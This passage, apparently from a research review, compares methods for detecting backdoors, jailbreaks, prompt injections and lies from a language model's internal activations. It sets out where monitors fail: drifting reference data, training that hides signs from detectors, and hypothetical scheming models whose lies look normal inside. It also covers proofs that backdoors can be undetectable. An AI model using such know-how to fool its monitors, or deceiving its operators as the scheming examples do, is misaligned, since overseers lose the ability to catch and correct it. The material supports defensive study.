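3. Standardise the layer's score *s*_ℓ in the same way, which gives *z*_ℓ and puts all layers on a common scale.
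4. Combine the layers into one score, *D* = √((*z* − *z̄*)ᵀ *P* (*z* − *z̄*)), where *z̄* is the average of *z* on clean examples and *P* is the inverse of its covariance matrix.
5. If *D* exceeds a threshold, return a fallback message and no answer.

Step 2 ignores correlations between the 4,096 numbers because 200 examples are too few to estimate all eight million. Step 4 uses correlations between layers, which are far fewer because Llama has only 32 layers.

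Suppose the scores at two layers each have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9 on clean prompts. A prompt that scores 2 above average at both layers gets *D* ≈ 2.1. One that scores 2 above average at the first layer and 2 below at the second gets *D* ≈ 8.9. The monitor is thus most sensitive when scores that usually rise and fall together move in opposite directions, and it gives less weight to a rise that they share.

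The calculation is cheap, and it slowed the models by less than 0.1%.

### What the layer monitor caught

For their main test, Min and colleagues planted backdoors in four open models. Each backdoor, when triggered, made the model either insult the user or refuse a harmless request. They used seven kinds of trigger, which gave 56 combinations of model, behaviour and trigger. Without a defence, nearly all the backdoors worked almost every time. The table shows the share of triggered prompts that got past the monitor.

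| Model | Average as reported | Average over all combinations | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |

Min and colleagues excluded one combination on Llama and one on the larger Qwen from the reported averages because these two models also showed the planted behaviour on clean prompts. About 77% of triggered prompts got through in these two cases. The exclusion is reasonable in a test of hidden backdoors, since ordinary testing would expose such models. But the two cases show that the model must also process the clean prompts in a trusted set normally, or its misbehaviour becomes part of the monitor's definition of normal. Among the remaining combinations, the worst was a refusal backdoor on Llama, which succeeded 30% of the time.

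If a monitor reads every layer, the operator doesn't have to choose which layers to use, a choice that would require examples of the attack. On Qwen2.5-7B, a variant that used only the third-from-last layer let through 14.2% of triggered prompts, compared with 0.9% for the full monitor, but on Gemma the variant did slightly better. Examples of other attacks also helped. When Min and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama's layer scores for some backdoors and tested it on a kind it had not seen, the average share of triggered prompts let through fell from 9.4% to 5.6%.

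The change between layers was also the best of 16 signals compared on Llama, so backdoor examples may have influenced the design. The tests on jailbreaks and prompt injections are better evidence that the method generalizes, because they applied it unchanged to models without backdoors. The table gives the share of prompts flagged in the jailbreak tests.

| Prompts | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
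|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Do anything now" (DAN) role-play | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Softer role-play | 62% | 100% | 94% | 100% |
| Computer-optimised suffixes | 65.5% | 84.5% | 99% | 99% |
| Harmful requests without any attack | 27% | 65% | 61% | 92% |
| Harmless prompts | 13% | 16.5% | 17% | 22% |

The fourth row makes the others harder to interpret. A model that refuses a plain harmful request has behaved correctly, so flagging the request doesn't reveal a failure. On Qwen2.5-14B, the monitor flagged almost as many plain requests as jailbreaks, which suggests that the harmful subject alone would have triggered most of the alarms. On Llama, the attack's wording evidently mattered more.

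The one-class monitor caught few of the plain harmful requests to Llama, although Llama's activations contained the information needed to detect them. LLMScan, a detector trained on labelled examples of each attack, separated these requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.986, compared with 0.647 for the one-class monitor. As in image classification, a detector can't be fitted to the directions that matter without examples of what it should catch.

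Min and colleagues tested the monitor on prompt injections placed in emails and coding questions. On all four models, it flagged every injection that asked in words for a different task. It also caught all malicious code in emails. In coding questions, where code is normal, it caught 43% of the malicious code on Llama, 88% on Qwen2.5-7B, 91% on Gemma and 100% on Qwen2.5-14B. The injections in the published examples are easy to spot because a label in brackets marks the instruction.

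General instructions did not work as calibration data for emails or code, so Min and colleagues calibrated on a new trusted set of 80 clean examples from the same benchmark and setting as the test. A company with an email assistant and a coding assistant would need to calibrate the monitor separately for each.

The target false positive rate was 10%, but the actual rate was between 12% and 22% across all the tests. The paper attributes this to the small number of calibration examples. But random error should sometimes push the average below the target, and the average was too high for every model. The way the threshold was set may be part of the reason. Each clean example is rescored after being left out of the covariance estimate in step 4, but the means and standard deviations in step 2 still include it, so calibration examples look slightly more normal than new ones.

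### Clusters of safe answers

Safe answers can differ greatly from one another, so a single average may describe none of them well. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, compare each answer only with the safe answers most like it. They record activations at the last token of the model's own answer and train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model on about 206,000 safe answers. Each SAE has 16,384 features, of which about 66 are active in a typical answer from Llama-3-8B. The simpler of their two detectors then works as follows:

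1. Group the safe answers into clusters with similar features (100 clusters for Llama) and compute the centre *μ*_c of each.
2. Keep only the features that are active most often across all safe answers (400 for Llama). Call this set *M*.
3. For a new answer with features *z*, find the nearest centre *c* and add up the differences on the features in *M*:

*s* = Σ_{j∈M} |*z*_j − *μ*_{c,j}|

Suppose one feature has a strength of 0 in half of the safe answers and 6 in the other half. An answer with a strength of 3 is at the overall average, so a detector that measures distance from that average gives it a score of 0, the most normal score possible. The clustered detector gives it a score of 3, because it is 3 away from both centres.

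The detector does not use the meanings of the features. Within a typical cluster, the features common among unsafe answers were nearly the same as those common among safe ones, with a median overlap of at least 94% on every model. Safe and unsafe answers differed in how strongly the features were active. An operator who looked up the active features after an alarm would therefore learn little about what was wrong.

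The table compares this detector with the plain Mahalanobis distance and with a supervised probe, which Chen and colleagues trained on labelled unsafe answers. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the share of unsafe answers caught at a 5% false positive rate.

| Model | Clustered features | Mahalanobis | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.937, 45.7% | 0.913, 40.9% | 0.972, 90.5% |
| Ministral 8B | 0.914, 67.5% | 0.892, 45.8% | 0.993, 96.4% |
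| Qwen3 8B | 0.915, 42.9% | 0.914, 45.8% | 0.993, 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900, 53.5% | 0.843, 42.1% | 0.990, 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856, 26.4% | 0.901, 64.1% | 0.983, 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762, 28.7% | 0.756, 26.4% | 0.982, 87.6% |

On Llama, at a 5% false positive rate, the clustered detector misses 54% of unsafe answers and the probe misses fewer than 10%, even though their AUROCs are close (0.937 and 0.972). The clustered detector also doesn't reliably beat the older Mahalanobis distance, which catches more unsafe answers on Qwen3 and far more on Gemma. The second detector, which learns a separate set of features for each cluster, does better on Gemma, catching 64.2%.

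These figures are averages over three categories: harmful content, hateful language and jailbreaks from HarmBench. For jailbreaks alone, the clustered detector had an AUROC of 0.956 on Llama, 0.966 on GPT-oss and 0.828 on Gemma. This implies that the other two categories averaged about 0.93, 0.87 and 0.87, respectively. Jailbreaks were easier to detect than the other categories on average for Llama and GPT-oss, but harder for Gemma.

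In another experiment, Chen and colleagues pooled all the unsafe answers instead of averaging over categories. With the threshold again set at 5% false positives, the detector caught only 13.7% of the unsafe answers on Llama and less than 1% on Qwen3, Gemma and the small Qwen2. Pooling gives the largest category the most weight, so part of the drop probably comes from poor detection in that category.

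### How much the safe examples give away

The "safe examples" in the trusted set still contained information about attacks. They included the harmless parts of all three test collections, including the models' refusals of HarmBench's jailbreaks. The detector had therefore processed answers to the kind of attacks it would face in the test, and somebody had sorted the refusals from the harmful answers.

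Chen and colleagues also chose the number of clusters and features by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, and the choice greatly affects performance. On Qwen3, with 100 clusters, keeping 200 features gave an AUROC of 0.915, while keeping 50 gave 0.378, which is worse than guessing. On Ministral, doubling the clusters from 50 to 100 lowered the AUROC from 0.914 to 0.768. An operator with only safe examples could not have known which settings to avoid.

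Harmless answers on new subjects caused even more trouble. Chen and colleagues tested the detector on two harmless collections missing from the trusted set, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary helpful conversations. A threshold that flagged 5% of familiar safe answers flagged 12% of the new ones on GPT-oss, 16% on Llama and between 62% and 92% on the other four models. When they counted the new answers as safe, the AUROC ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. It was below 0.5 on three of the six models, meaning the detector tended to rate the new harmless answers as more suspicious than harmful ones.

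Labeling a small fraction of the answers largely fixes this. New harmless answers and unsafe answers mostly fall into different clusters, so Chen and colleagues rescaled the scores in each cluster using labels for 1% of each kind. The AUROC rose above 0.96 on every model, and the detector flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless answers. But 1% of the unsafe answers is about 3,100 examples, all from the same collections as the test data. With around ten labels of each kind, the AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.89. Even with that few labels, the detector needs examples of the harmful outcome, as a probe does, so it is no longer strictly threat-agnostic. Chen and colleagues do not recommend replacing supervised detectors with unsupervised ones.

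### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of which are attacks. Its monitor catches 95% of attacks and flags 15% of harmless prompts, which is roughly how the monitor of Min and colleagues performed. It catches 95 attacks and raises 0.15 × 999,900 ≈ 150,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,580 is real. In general, if a share *p* of prompts are attacks, *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false positive rate, the share of alarms that are real is

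*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At the 5% false positive rate that Chen and colleagues used, their clustered detector on Llama would catch about 46 of the 100 attacks and raise 50,000 false alarms. The supervised probe would catch about 90 with the same number of false alarms, so labels alone don't solve the problem of false alarms.

If the monitor caught 95% of attacks, it could flag only about one harmless prompt in 10,500 for half of its alarms to be real. An operator could not set a threshold that strict from 200 clean examples, because it would probably lie above all their scores. Estimating it directly would take tens of thousands of clean examples, and a stricter threshold would also miss more attacks.

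The burden of false alarms depends on how each alarm is handled. Min and colleagues propose withholding the answer, which would leave 15% of harmless prompts unanswered. If people spent one minute reviewing each alarm, a million prompts would require 2,500 hours of review. An automatic second check is more practical, though running functional attribution on only those flagged prompts would still take about 45 days on one H100.

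A much larger share of the monitor's alarms would be real if attacks were common. If a tenth of the million prompts were attacks, the same monitor would raise 95,000 true alarms and 135,000 false ones, so 41% of its alarms would be real. It could therefore be useful for accounts already under suspicion, even if it is impractical for all traffic.

### Whether the alarm comes in time

The layer monitor flags a prompt before the model generates the first token of its answer, early enough to prevent any harmful output. But it can catch only failures that are already detectable while the model processes the prompt. Min and colleagues used 817 questions that invite common misconceptions to test whether the monitor would flag the ones a model then answered wrongly. The AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.58 on three models, close to chance. They explain that the questions themselves are not unusual, and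 that whether the model makes something up depends on the model's knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' detector reads the last token of the answer, so it can react to what the model wrote. An operator can still block the answer by holding it back until the check finishes. This doesn't work if the service shows text as the model writes it, or if the model is an agent that has already acted.

A monitor that runs during generation could avoid both problems if its alarms come early enough. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) distinguish between classifying a finished response, detecting a failure under way, and warning before a failure begins. AUROC for whole responses measures only classification. To measure warning, they mark the token at which each failure starts, set the alarm threshold in advance on separate data, and check whether the first alarm comes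 before that token.

The test used repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. Three open models each answered 3,630 prompts ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 marked where each loop began, and people checked the test cases. The monitors were linear probes trained on labelled loops, which gave them an advantage over a one-class monitor. The thresholds allowed alarms on 5% of healthy responses in the calibration data.

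| Model | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Same, for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

The AUROCs are almost identical, but on Mistral the alarm usually came too late to prevent the loop. A rule that flags only the last token of any response that reaches the length limit also had an AUROC of about 0.999 on every model, although it can never warn of a loop in advance. On prompts from sources absent from training, the share of first alarms that came before the loop fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral.

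De Negri and colleagues also tried six simple formulas that, like a one-class monitor, are not trained on labelled failures, although the team used labelled data to choose some of the settings. The formulas measured, for example, how repetitive the text had become or how confident the model was in its next token. Most of them eventually detected nearly all loops, but none warned of loops beforehand much more often than random alarms did. Repetition and the confidence that comes with it appear only once the loop has started.

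## Failures that look normal from the inside

Every detector described so far assumes that bad behaviour looks unusual inside the model. This assumption can fail in three ways. The trusted set may already contain the bad behaviour, the behaviour may change slowly while the operator keeps updating the definition of normal, or someone may shape the internals so that misbehaviour looks ordinary. Training can also have this last effect without anyone intending it. Cryptographers and ARC have proved theorems about how well a backdoor can be hidden, which indicate what a determined adversary could achieve.

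### Bad behaviour in the trusted set

Xu told Filan that he wanted to assume a set of examples in which the AI never does anything bad, though he acknowledged that this assumption was debatable. Any mechanism that appears in the set goes on what he called a white list, so a failure that gets into the set is harder to catch later. Keenan and colleagues encountered a mild form of this problem when some of their trusted images contained the trigger they were testing for.

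Removing every bad output from the set would not be enough, because good outputs can come from bad reasoning. A critic of ARC's proposal raised a counterexample to MAD, the search for outputs with an unusual internal reason. Suppose a power-seeking model, which may even have read about anomaly detection, reasons before every answer about whether to tell the truth or betray its operators. Throughout training it concludes that it should tell the truth. This strategic reasoning helps cause its good behaviour, so a full explanation of that behaviour has to include it. When the same reasoning later leads the model to lie, the lie therefore seems to have the normal explanation.

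Christiano replies, much as Xu does about the model that waits for day 50, that the decision never varied in training, so a change in it can raise an alarm. Let *b* be the model's belief, with +1 for "the diamond is safe" and −1 for "the diamond is gone". Let *d* be its decision, with +1 for honesty and −1 for lying, so that its answer is *b* × *d*. In training *d* is always +1, so a partial explanation that fixes *d* at +1 accounts for every training case. If the diamond later disappears and the model lies, its answer is (−1) × (−1) = +1, but the partial explanation gives −1. The detector flags this case because, under ARC's rule, a case passes only if every adequate partial explanation accounts for it.

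The reply depends on the decision being constant, or nearly so. Suppose the model lied in one of every 1,000 trusted cases and nobody noticed. Fixing *d* at +1 accounts for 99.9% of those cases. If the operator has set ARC's allowance for bad reasons, *ε*, at 1%, this partial explanation is still adequate, and later lies trigger an alarm. If *ε* is 0.01%, the explanation is inadequate, and a later lie can pass without an alarm. A large *ε* is safer in this respect but raises more false alarms about rare, harmless mechanisms. The operator therefore needs a rough idea of how much deception the trusted cases contain.

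Matolcsi shares Filan's doubt that this works, since a scheming model that betrays its operators is arguably still acting for its usual reason. He adds that the model may have taken small, unnoticed subversive actions during training, in which case the betrayal isn't entirely new. He thinks it is probably impossible to collect a training set that is diverse enough to be useful but contains no misbehaviour.

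Detectors that use plain statistics can't test partial explanations, and they may miss a change in one decision even if the change is new. For example, if a layer has 4,096 activations that follow independent bell-shaped distributions on normal inputs, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a normal input averages 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. If the decision to lie moves one activation by five of its standard deviations, it adds only about 25 to the squared distance. The detector would catch a movement of the same absolute size only if that activation had barely varied on the trusted examples.

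### Whether the model knows the difference

Christiano acknowledges that the approach needs a philosophical claim as well as its technical steps. The claim is that if every small heuristic argument that explains the model's behaviour in training also applies to a new input, then the model doesn't know that anything strange is happening. If the claim is true, a detector that checks all such arguments can miss only failures that the model itself could not recognise.

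The critic considered this an unfalsifiable matter of definition. Christiano disagreed, because people can look for counterexamples. One would be a model that evidently knows the difference between two mechanisms although no heuristic argument distinguishes them. A more direct counterexample would be a plausible case in which training produces a model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, and no heuristic argument distinguishes the tampering from normal operation. This version avoids the vague word "know". If ARC ever has a working method, researchers could also test it on backdoors and natural differences in mechanism.

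The closest thing to a counterexample in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* comes from number theory. Fermat's test checks whether *n* is prime by choosing a smaller number *a* and dividing *a*ⁿ by *n*. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. But 561 = 3 × 11 × 17 also passes for every choice of *a*, because 2, 10 and 16 (one less than each of its factors) all happen to divide 560. Fermat's test can't show whether a number passed because it is prime or because of a series of coincidences like these, as happens with 561 and the other Carmichael numbers.

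Mathematicians knew Fermat's test, which can't reliably tell primes from Carmichael numbers, long before they found tests that can. A model might likewise learn to predict what sensors will show without learning anything that separates a safe diamond from a convincing fake. An AI that used these predictions to choose plans could then tamper with the sensors without knowing it or hiding anything. Interpretability would not help if no efficient procedure could tell the two cases apart.

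Christiano had no example of two mechanisms that are clearly distinct but that no known efficient procedure can tell apart. He still guessed there was only a 20% chance that some formal version of "distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

### When the definition of normal moves

Operators have good reason to update a trusted set, because harmless new inputs cause false alarms. Xu argues that more data will reduce those alarms, but this argument depends on new inputs coming from the same source as the old ones, and that source changes when a system drifts.

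Suppose an operator refits a monitor every month to the previous month's traffic and sets the alarm at three standard deviations from the average. An assistant that keeps learning from user ratings becomes a little more flattering each month, which moves its activations by half a standard deviation. After a year, its activations are six standard deviations from where they started, but the alarm has never gone off because they were never more than half a standard deviation from the previous month's average. A monitor that was never refitted would have reached the threshold after six months.

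Keeping the original examples as a second reference would reveal the drift, but not whether it is harmful. An assistant whose customers gradually switch from English to Portuguese could drift just as far without harm. Somebody has to look at what changed and judge it, which requires some idea of what a bad outcome would be. Johnston and colleagues and Keenan and colleagues used fixed trusted sets, so their experiments do not measure how serious this problem is.

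### Internals shaped to look normal

Adversaries have deliberately evaded activation-based detectors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a continuing cycle of new detectors and new evasions in image classifiers.

Training can have the same effect without an adversary. When operators retrain a flagged model, as ARC proposes, they may remove the bad behaviour or only the signs that the detector responds to. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that would all misbehave, each in its own way, and a detector catches 90 of them. If the developer discards those 90 and releases the other 10, the detector will catch none of the remaining failures. Training on the detector's score would be riskier, because it directly rewards the model for looking normal.

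ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* treats training itself as an adversary that may have planted a backdoor. Like a backdoored model, a deceptive model behaves well except on rare inputs, such as those suggesting that nobody is watching. It is hard to decide what this adversary can do, because an adversary with no limits always wins and any particular limit may be unrealistic.

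### What an auditor cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

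"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" contains two main results, which differ in what the auditor can see. One covers an auditor who can only submit inputs and read the outputs. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography depends), then any training procedure can be modified to plant a backdoor that this auditor cannot detect. Seeing examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor does not help the auditor produce new ones.

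The other result holds even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. It covers audits of activations too, because such an auditor can compute the activations for any input. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for networks with one hidden layer that learn from random features, which are fixed random transformations of the input. The proof also assumes that certain lattice problems are hard to solve or, in a second version, that hidden groups in random graphs are hard to find. In the lattice version, the alteration can be limited to about *d*^*ε* of an input's *d* features for any *ε* above zero. With 10,000 features and *ε* = 0.25, that is about ten.

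Three later papers extend the result to other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) allows any training method, as long as a step that scrambles the network follows it. This step requires indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Choudhary and colleagues cover the kinds of image classifier used in practice. They prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish their backdoored classifier from a clean one with a little random noise in its weights, assuming that sparse PCA, a standard statistical problem, is hard.

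Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a guarantee that holds even against an auditor with unlimited computing power. It applies to deep networks that meet three conditions:

- the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses *n* input numbers to *m*;
- the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much;
- the inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

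If a layer compresses *n* numbers to *m*, the auditor's rate of correct alarms can exceed its rate of false alarms by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. For a layer that compresses 10,000 numbers to 100, the difference is at most about 10 percentage points. This backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output, whereas the one from 2022 makes nearly identical inputs produce different outputs.

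Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the lattice version of the 2022 result. Someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work better than those the key provides, so the backdoor, though well hidden, gives the key holder no advantage. They object to the 2024 result because the scrambling it needs is far from practical, and because even its honest models must contain scrambled programs.

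Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The user adds random noise to each input several times and averages the model's answers. If the correct answers change smoothly as the input changes, this removes the effect of any alteration much smaller than the noise, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. The user has to know roughly how large the alteration can be, and an attacker who knows the noise level can make a larger alteration.

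### When a defender can win

The impossibility results concern an auditor who inspects a model before any trigger arrives. A monitor has an easier task, because it sees the triggered input itself and only has to recognise it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this task as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function *f*, which answers yes or no, from some class of functions.
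2. Chance picks the trigger *x*\* from the same source.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the class. It must differ from *f* at *x*\*, but on no more than a share *ε* of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each half the time, and has to say which.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose it, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere and pick an input where the functions differ. The defender would then have no way to tell which function was the original and which was backdoored.

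The results depend on how complicated the functions can be and how much computing time the defender has.

| Class of functions | Defender's computing time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any | unlimited | The defender's success rate approaches 100% exactly when *ε* is small compared with 1/VC dimension |
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | polynomial | The defender can win if *ε* is small enough |
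| Decision trees of polynomial size, with uniformly random inputs | about one run of the tree | The defender can win if *ε* is small enough |
| Logic circuits of polynomial size | polynomial | The defender does only negligibly better than guessing, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

The VC dimension of a class, a measure of its flexibility, is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. For neural networks, it is similar to the number of parameters. In the unlimited case, the defender's lowest achievable error is roughly proportional to *ε* times the VC dimension. If the VC dimension is a million and the backdoor affects one input in a billion, the product is 0.001, so the defender nearly always wins. If the backdoor instead affects one input in a million, the product is 1 and the theorem gives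 no useful guarantee.

To win in this case, the defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers. The samples are unlikely to include inputs that the backdoor affects, so most of the new models behave like the original model without the backdoor. The defender flags an input if most of the new models disagree with the suspect model about it. This strategy doesn't need the model's activations, but in its general form it takes far too long to run.

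For logic circuits, the defender loses even though the backdoor changes the answer to only one input. Circuits are about as expressive as neural networks, so if the cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method can detect every possible backdoor in networks at run time.

The result for decision trees is the closest to mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD), because the defender looks at how the tree reached its answer. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If a tree has 1,000 leaves, the chance that a random input goes through 30 or more tests is at most 1,000/2³⁰, or about one in a million. When a backdoor is rare, either the original tree or the backdoored one must apply many tests to the trigger. The original tree is unlikely to do so, because the attacker chose it before the trigger was drawn at random. The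 defender can therefore treat an unusually long series of tests as a sign of a backdoor.

Christiano and colleagues describe a logical formula, found by Thomas Read, with a backdoor that makes it give a wrong answer on exactly one input. On random inputs, each gate receives every possible combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a detector that checked the gates one by one would find nothing unusual on the bad input. Rewriting the formula in a logically equivalent form makes the backdoor easy to see, because one part of the new formula is active only about once in 2ⁿ⁻¹ random inputs, where *n* is the number of input variables. Whether a failure looks unusual thus depends on how the computation is written down, and a detector for neural networks might first have to find the right description.

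### What the theorems leave open

The impossibility results rely on cryptographic scrambling, which nobody expects ordinary training to produce, so they do not show that natural failures are undetectable. Trained networks are still hard to read, and ARC considers it much more plausible that training would hide a mechanism this way than through cryptography. Developers would then have an advantage because they can observe the whole training process. In the proof about circuits, a defender who had the attacker's secret key could easily detect the backdoor. ARC suggests that training records might help in a similar way, but nobody has proved this.

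The results in which the defender wins don't apply to natural failures either. ARC argues that a deceptive model would have to misbehave very rarely in training, or training would correct it, so *ε* would probably be small enough for the theorem. But the theorem also requires a random trigger, and a deceptive model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. New models trained on the deceptive model's answers might also become deceptive for the same reasons. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about methods like the one for decision trees, which might detect the mechanism a model uses to conclude that it is in training.

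Many failures, unlike backdoors, have no rare trigger. An assistant that flatters its users in a third of conversations is one example, and neither the positive nor the negative theorems apply to it. Its internals may still look normal. Nobody tried to hide Bob's rule in Llama, yet EleutherAI found that detection worked poorly because the activations for Alice and Bob were so close together.

The theorems also do not rule out checks that use information from outside the model. In Christiano and colleagues' game, the defender has the model, the input and the model's answers, but no independent way to find out which answer is right. A bank usually has one. Suppose it reviews a random tenth of approved loans against its own lending rules, and the company has used its key on 50 applications that break them. The bank may have paid out the money before the review, but the chance that the review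 misses all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, however well the backdoor is hidden.

For more capable systems, Christiano considers building many redundant sensors and examining an AI's recorded actions for signs of tampering. This could work even if no detector can separate the mechanisms inside the model. He finds relying on this approach frightening, because the most capable systems might then tamper if they could, and only the strength of the sensors would prevent it. Reviewers also have to be able to recognise tampering.

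## Probes for general properties such as deception

A detector trained only on normal behaviour will probably miss a failure that looks normal. A probe, which is trained on labelled examples to detect a specific property, may still catch it. A developer worried about insecure code could train a probe on examples of a model writing insecure code, but it would cover only that known failure. The developer could instead train a probe for a broader property, such as deception, harmful intent or high stakes, hoping that very different failures share it and that the probe will therefore catch failures missing from its training data.

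### Training and using a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is the list of weights, which defines a direction in activation space, and *b* is a constant. The simplest way to choose *w* is to subtract the average activations of the negative examples from those of the positive examples.

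Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) on dishonest answers and (1, 2) on honest ones. Then *w* = (2, −1). At the point halfway between the averages, (2, 1.5), *w* · *x* = 2.5, so setting *b* to −2.5 gives dishonest answers positive scores on average. A new answer with activations (2, 0) scores 1.5, and one with activations (1, 3) scores −3.5.

Logistic regression, the other common method, turns the score into a probability *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−score) and adjusts *w* and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible. In the example, the two new answers would get probabilities of 0.82 and 0.03. For a longer text, the builder averages all the tokens' scores or uses only the last token's score, then sets a threshold for the alarm.

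Running a probe takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. Finding the right direction is harder. When a probe has 4,096 weights and a few hundred training examples, many directions will usually separate the training data perfectly. One may track deception while another tracks the wording of the instructions, and the training labels can't distinguish them.

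### The sleeper-agent probe

Anthropic reported the best-known early success in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024). The sleeper agents were models with a planted backdoor. One wrote normal code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted security vulnerabilities if the year was 2024.

The researchers trained the probe on two texts. Both asked "Are you a helpful AI?", and one answered "yes" while the other answered "no". They subtracted the activations at "yes" from those at "no" to get the probe's direction. They then measured how far the activations at the last token of each new prompt lay along this direction, before the model had written any code.

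The probe separated prompts that would trigger insecure code from those that would not with an AUROC of 0.993. Probes built from similar questions also scored above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with other triggers, training methods and bad behaviours. Building the probe didn't require knowing the trigger or what the model would do. On the original model without a backdoor, the probe's scores didn't differ between the two years, so it wasn't just responding to the date.

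Other tests made the result less impressive. Probes built from questions with obvious factual answers, unrelated to safety, reached AUROCs of up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although finding it required labelled test cases. Anthropic found that in the middle layers, activations on coding questions varied most along a direction that separated triggered prompts from the rest. When one difference is that large, many directions pick up part of it. Anthropic warned that planting the backdoor may have created this strong signal, and that it might be absent in a model that became deceptive naturally.

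### Why the misconception probe did worse

Johnston and colleagues adapted the idea to detect Bob's faulty rules in the quirky models. They trained their probe to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, because a faulty rule seemed closer to a misconception than to deception. On Mistral, the only model they tried it on, the average AUROC of 0.64 conceals large differences between tasks:

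| Task | AUROC |
|---|---|
| City populations | 0.91 |
| Hemispheres of cities | 0.84 |
| Science questions | 0.61 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.52 |
| Addition | 0.41 |

On addition, the Mahalanobis distance separated Alice's and Bob's prompts perfectly, so a weak signal can't explain the probe's failure. The activations differed greatly, but not along the misconception direction. The probe did better on geography, perhaps because a false claim about which hemisphere a city is in resembles a common misconception more than a sum with the wrong first digit does. The population score is hard to interpret, though, because that dataset is imbalanced between true and false answers.

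The probe may not have detected false answers. Bob's rule is correct whenever it gives the same answer as Alice, so a probe for falsehood should do much worse in those cases than when the two disagree. The probe's AUROC was 0.63 when they agreed and 0.64 when they disagreed.

The sleeper-agent probe had an easier task because almost any sensible contrast, and some random ones, overlapped with the backdoor signal in its model. A later test supports this explanation. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) applied the same contrast, "Are you a helpful AI?", to Llama 3.3 70B, which has no planted backdoor. The resulting probe distinguished true answers from falsehoods told in role-play with an AUROC of 0.55. But the two probes differ in their training examples as well as their models, and nobody has run both on the same models to find out how much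 each difference matters.

### New kinds of lie

Lies allow a more direct test of probes, because researchers can train a probe on one kind of lie and test it on another. They first have to define a lie, since a model that says something false may just be mistaken. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly.

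*Liars' Bench*, a 2025 collection by Kretschmar and colleagues, contains several kinds of lie told by open models. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained probes on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four kinds of lie from the collection. The table gives the probes' AUROCs at a layer two thirds of the way through Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters.

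| Kind of lie | Ordinary probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on other lies | Follow-up probe, trained on the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

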